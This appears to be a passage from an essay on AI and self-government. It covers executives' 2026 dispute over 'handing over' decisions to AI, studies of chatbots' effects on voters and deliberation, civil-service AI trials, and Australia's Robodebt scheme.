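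Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want AI to take over decisions in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". But Amodei had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

Executives at other companies objected to the idea without naming Anthropic. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," wrote Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, told Axios that expecting a handover is extremely common in AI safety circles. He added, "People don't always think it's good. Some people do."

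*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei replied the same day and called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that neither efficiency nor security could ever justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, which he said would not be justified even if it made decisions faster. In his view, Axios had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task, such as designing a cancer drug.

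In Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Amodei also accuses his rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him. Axios stood by its reporting, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

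All these executives say they oppose letting AI govern, and all have a commercial reason to sound reassuring. They disagree more about which of them is sincere. Amodei's distinction is useful but hard to apply in government, because an agent that decides whether a disabled person qualifies for benefits is both completing a task and governing that person. Athens's coin tester was in a similar position, but the citizens who had to accept his judgment could also change his instructions.

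Castro also quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5 to 20 years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore". If he is right, citizens could keep all their formal powers without knowing how to use them.

### What AI use does to voters and officials

So far, chatbots do not seem to make voters less informed. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues estimated in 2025 that up to 13 percent of eligible British voters had used one to look for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 election. In randomized trials with 2,858 people, talking to a chatbot increased belief in true political statements and reduced belief in false ones about as much as searching the internet did.

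But the answers contain many mistakes. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists check about 3,000 answers to questions about the news from four AI assistants. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers, most often with sources. They did not test what readers came to believe, so the two results are compatible. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes.

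Chatbots designed to persuade are more worrying. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training made the models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and the methods that worked best also tended to make them less accurate. But the participants had agreed to a political conversation, and many voters would just end the chat.

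AI can also help people deliberate. In a 2024 study by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, members of small groups wrote down their opinions on a political question. A model drafted a statement that most of them might accept, then revised it in response to their criticisms. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. As in Athens, the citizens delegated the drafting but still made the judgments themselves.

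Early trials of AI assistants in public administration have had mixed results. About 20,000 British civil servants who tried one in late 2024 said it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. If they were right, that equals the work of more than 1,100 full-time staff. But a separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no solid evidence that the time saved had raised productivity. Both trials tested assistants much weaker than current agents. A department that does save this much time could use it to check more decisions or to cut the jobs of the people who know how to check them.

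Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used a simple formula and not AI, shows the danger of automating decisions about people with little influence. From 2015 to 2019, the government checked whether welfare recipients had underreported their earnings by assuming they had earned their yearly income evenly across the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then claimed benefits for six months appeared to have earned A$1,000 every two weeks all year. The government treated the benefits as an overpayment and demanded money back.

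Hundreds of thousands of people received unlawful demands. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method was probably illegal without a change in the law, and a tribunal member ruled against it in 2017. The scheme continued until a recipient, Deanna Amato, took the government to court. An AI agent could have pointed out the mistake in seconds, but the government had already been told about it, and nobody had yet forced it to stop.
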